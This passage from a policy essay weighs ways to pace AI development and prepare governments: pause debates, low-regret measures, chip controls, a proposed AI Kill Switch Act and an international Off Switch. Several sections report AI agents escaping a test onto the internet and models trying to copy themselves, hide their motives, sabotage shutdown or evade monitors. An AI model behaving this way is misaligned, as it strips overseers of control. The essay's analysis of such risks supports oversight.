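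This reply works better for some rules than for others. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half of it to make its models more capable, while America has 9. Under the 15% cap, American companies could use 1.35 units to improve capabilities, compared with China's 0.5. If the minimum shares left only 5% for capabilities, American companies could use 0.45 units, slightly less than China. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed to keep advanced chips out of China, which is another objection Parrack considers.

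Pacing also delays benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Gan's 13% loss of services does not count deaths like that separately. But it also leaves out the benefits that a catastrophe would destroy, so we can't conclude from the 13% alone that pacing does more harm than good.

Some critics accept the aim but doubt that governments can carry it out. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because development might resume later from a worse position. Choosing a suitable speed sounds better to Leicht, but there is no agreement on what that means or how to enforce it. Leicht expects policymakers to rush into a flawed version if they don't work this out soon. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that officials could also use subjective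 risk assessments to punish companies they dislike. Rules about computing power are harder to abuse, because they apply equally to every company and auditors can check compliance against records.

### Where companies and governments stand

OpenAI endorsed the July letter, but only as preparation. The statement Mowshowitz reproduces says AI development may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of some of the other largest AI companies joined the call for a slowdown after Amodei's September essay.

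The US government has so far chosen voluntary safeguards. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. It has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

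On November 30, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. The essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to block dangerous models. To limit the speed of self-improvement, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

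Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but considers it too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates how much the proposals would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
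| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures are medians from the group's own forecasting model, with wide uncertainty. They are calculated as if the wait applies to every improved AI model and, for the longer period, as if it begins in January 2027.

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an agreement with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small.

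The dispute over a pause reflects a disagreement about how long safety research will take. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and will therefore probably require an agreement between the two countries.

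## What to prepare before the danger is clear

People who disagree about slowing AI development can still agree on what to build now in case the danger grows. In an August 2026 report on July's open letter from AI company employees, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended 23 measures that governments and companies could take without first deciding whether to slow development.

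The letter argues that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to control its pace would help. The institute found measurable support only for the first claim. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time.

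It is less clear that automation makes AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests showed a steeper trend beginning with its Mythos models, but as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. (In September Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster.)

The case for the other two claims is mostly qualitative. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, admit they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would have the government set danger thresholds in advance. If automated research passed one, companies would get incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and to serving customers. For now, they recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

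1. They target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. They do not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
5. They do not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

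These criteria protect against doing harm if the danger turns out to be small, but none of them requires a measure to be enough if the danger turns out to be large. A government could therefore adopt all 23 measures and still be unprepared.

### Naming the future one would regret

One can test whether a measure is low-regret by naming the future in which people would most regret taking it. The measure passes if the loss in that future is small compared with what it could save in others. Its opponents should name the future, since its supporters may not think of the worst one. The table applies the test to five of the institute's recommendations, using invented futures.

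| Measure | Future in which one would regret it most | What one would lose |
|---|---|---|
| More money for CAISI, the US testing center | Its tests miss a danger and reassure everyone | Caution that people would otherwise have shown |
| Openness about automated AI research | A rival learns something that helps it catch up | Part of the American lead |
| Technology to verify how others use AI chips | A country relies on it, and the other side finds a way to cheat | The protection an agreement was meant to give |
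| Risk guidelines developed with China | American companies follow them and Chinese companies don't | Some time |
| Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines | China would have agreed to limits, but the controls turn it against a deal | The agreement |

The Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have at least $84 million a year, a direct line to a senior official, and staff working inside the AI companies. The budget would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 1,200. Measuring what AI can do is useful in nearly every future, because people who want to speed up AI development need this information as much as people who want to slow it down. The greater danger is false reassurance, which CAISI could reduce by publishing how often its testers find faults deliberately planted in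 a model.

Openness also does well against the five criteria. The institute found that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' escape. It wants companies to share technical information voluntarily, such as how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments. It would have laws cover only risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how a model should behave. The institute argues that leading Chinese companies already know most of the general science, and it would let companies keep breakthroughs secret.

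But a low-regret measure can become law together with a riskier one. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would make companies report on the dangers of models they use internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would also bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If the federal rules proved too weak, that ban would cause much more regret than the reporting requirement. In November a sponsor published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new bill text had followed.

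Verification technology would let countries check each other's use of AI chips without seeing secret data. Power meters at a data center might show whether it is training models or serving customers. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of its work and compare the results. None of these methods is mature, and by the institute's count barely 50 people work on them worldwide. The institute proposes a competition with prizes for teams that break mock agreements without getting caught. If no country ever wanted an agreement, the money would be mostly wasted, though companies could still use the technology to prove to one another, for example, that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training.

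### Chip controls depend on a view of China

The Institute for Progress estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and is about eight months ahead. It thinks tighter controls could increase the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold. In the best case, those controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models might extend the lead to more than two years. American companies could then afford to spend more on safety.

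The US has since adopted one such control. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for chips that supply significant computing power this way, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Whether these controls meet the institute's criteria depends on one's view of the rivalry. Someone who wants America to stay ahead whatever happens will think the controls easily pass the third criterion. The fourth depends on whether America is the more cautious country, which people dispute. On the second criterion, they slow the spread of AI in China, though the institute replies that the chips would serve American users instead.

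The institute expects a longer lead to give America more leverage in negotiations, but the controls could also make China less willing to negotiate. A policy that doubled both America's lead and the enmity between the rivals would not make anyone safer in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

No one has to settle this question before developing guidelines with China. The institute suggests using a US–China dialogue on AI risk, planned for September 2026, to agree on how companies should manage automated research and which verification methods to prepare. American and Chinese companies had already signed a joint set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The guidelines would not require anyone to slow down, so little would be lost if China ignored them.

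### A switch for systems already in use

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 to ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous AI system. Moran thinks AI should keep advancing, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a *covered incident*, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or doing something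 unintended that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order could face fines of $20 million a day, which is more than the daily revenue of any system that earns less than $7.3 billion a year.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and used a model the company had not released. A regulator could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, but OpenAI could dispute that.

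The revenue rule may leave another gap. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If officials treated each model as a separate technology, the newest models would be exempt until at least the following year. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems. The bill doesn't give the Secretary the same power to change the exception for tests.

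A legal power to order a shutdown is also of little use if the system has escaped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that testers have already caught models trying all three. OpenAI could deactivate its model in July because it was still on the company's servers.

People would most regret the bill if a false alarm led officials to shut down a system that hospitals or power companies relied on. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

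### A switch for AI development

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose preparing an *Off Switch*, which consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, possibly for decades. They want governments to use it eventually, but they ask only that people who disagree "preserve the option to halt".

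Governments could build the Off Switch in stages, perhaps starting with the power to stop projects in one country. Many of its parts are also on the Institute for Progress's list, including better verification, protection against the theft of models, and intelligence on where the chips are. These are useful even if nobody ever orders a halt. The Off Switch mainly adds an authority that can make everyone stop, which is much harder to call low-regret. People would regret it most if AI turned out to be manageable and a government used its control over computing to entrench itself.

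Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse the Off Switch in this way. They rate the risk of harmful lock-in under their plan as medium, no higher than under the three alternatives they consider. They would reduce this risk by having many countries share control and accept the same rules. Their point about timing is good because countries can negotiate such safeguards more carefully before an emergency than during one.

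### Preparing to withstand harm

A government can also prepare by making society better able to cope with harm from any source. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this kind of *resilience*. They reject limits on who can obtain powerful AI because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat them. They also think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, so policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

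Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups and consider three of them "no regret". These cover strengthening democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and practical defenses such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that the fourth group, which includes publishing model weights and encouraging competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, although changing course would not help with models already published.

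People can accept most of this advice without seeing AI as a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls that premise "deeply wrong" but allows that the policy conclusions may be correct, partly because falling behind on defense would be especially dangerous if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

Resilience has worked in computer security, where the response to early internet worms was better software and faster repairs, not restrictions on who could use a computer. Resilience may be harder to achieve in biology. The Institute for Progress warns that an engineered disease could spread faster than factories could produce protective equipment and medicines, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defenses will keep up. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker still needs materials, equipment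 and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to get, for example by having DNA manufacturers screen their orders.

The disagreement affects how far to rely on resilience, but the first steps are much the same. The Institute for Progress also recommends screening DNA orders and spending $80 million a year on a system to detect new diseases early. That system would be useful in a natural pandemic even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

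### Paying for an option and keeping it usable

An option costs money to hold, and the government may never use it. Most of these costs are modest. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data center where testers could study dangerous models, and $277–345 million for a larger one. Skilled people may be scarcer than money. If a government hired many of the 50 or so verification specialists, it could slow other work in the field, at least until it had trained more.

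The measures could also stop working before anyone uses them. The institute thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train in 2026 would cost $1 million in 2028, far below the Kill Switch Act's threshold of about $100 million. Regulators would then have to watch many more developers. Barnett and Scher accept that powerful AI could eventually become too widespread for an Off Switch to work.

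Institutions can lose their skills as well. Experts may leave if they can't count on their jobs. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But Congress had not settled next year's science budgets by late November, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11 (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). CAISI's staff get regular practice from testing new models, but officials responsible for an emergency shutdown would have to hold drills to stay in practice.

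### Misuse and false alarms

Powers that a government creates for one emergency can spread to other uses. Kapoor and Narayanan point to US attempts to restrict encryption, which later became essential to online banking. They also cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Courts may not be a reliable check. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional in 2026, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's.

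Kapoor and Narayanan think a power needs more justification if officials can use it before any harm has occurred, if it restricts people who did not cause the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The Kill Switch Act is fairly easy to defend on these grounds. Congress would have to pass it, and officials could give orders only after an incident and only to the company whose system was involved. A worldwide halt would need a much stronger justification, because it would stop companies that had done nothing wrong.

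The act's safeguards could still be better. The Secretary has to report each order to Congress, and a company can challenge it in court. But an appeal to the Secretary does not suspend the order, and the bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts. Congress could make orders expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended them.

Having a switch could also tempt officials to use it too soon. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one month out of 200, and monitors detect 90% of emergencies but also raise a false alarm in 2% of quiet months. Fewer than one alarm in five would be real. Shutting everything down at each alarm would be worthwhile only if an emergency did more than about five times as much harm as a shutdown. For a milder threat, officials should start with a less disruptive step, such as slowing the system down while they investigate. Requiring proof that an incident has already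 happened would prevent many false alarms, but Barnett and Scher warn that waiting too long to halt development could be fatal.

Supporters of preparation reply that a government without good tools may do something worse in a panic. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a ban on new data centers, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using AI for other purposes, including defense.

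### Preparation as an excuse

Governments and companies could also use preparations as a reason not to act. They might fund research on verification, hold talks with China and announce that they had dealt with the problem. This worries people who think the danger is already clear, such as Lifland, who wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. The Institute for Progress does not think automated research justifies restrictions yet, so it can recommend preparing without acting. Lifland can support the same preparations but would not accept them as a substitute for a pause.

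Preparation can also finish too late. In Gan's model, a pause does more harm than good if it starts after about month 16, so verification technology that was ready in month 17 would come too late. A government can guard against this by setting a deadline for each tool and choosing in advance which cruder measure to use if the danger comes first. For an international agreement, the cruder measure would probably be large-scale inspections or closing data centers.
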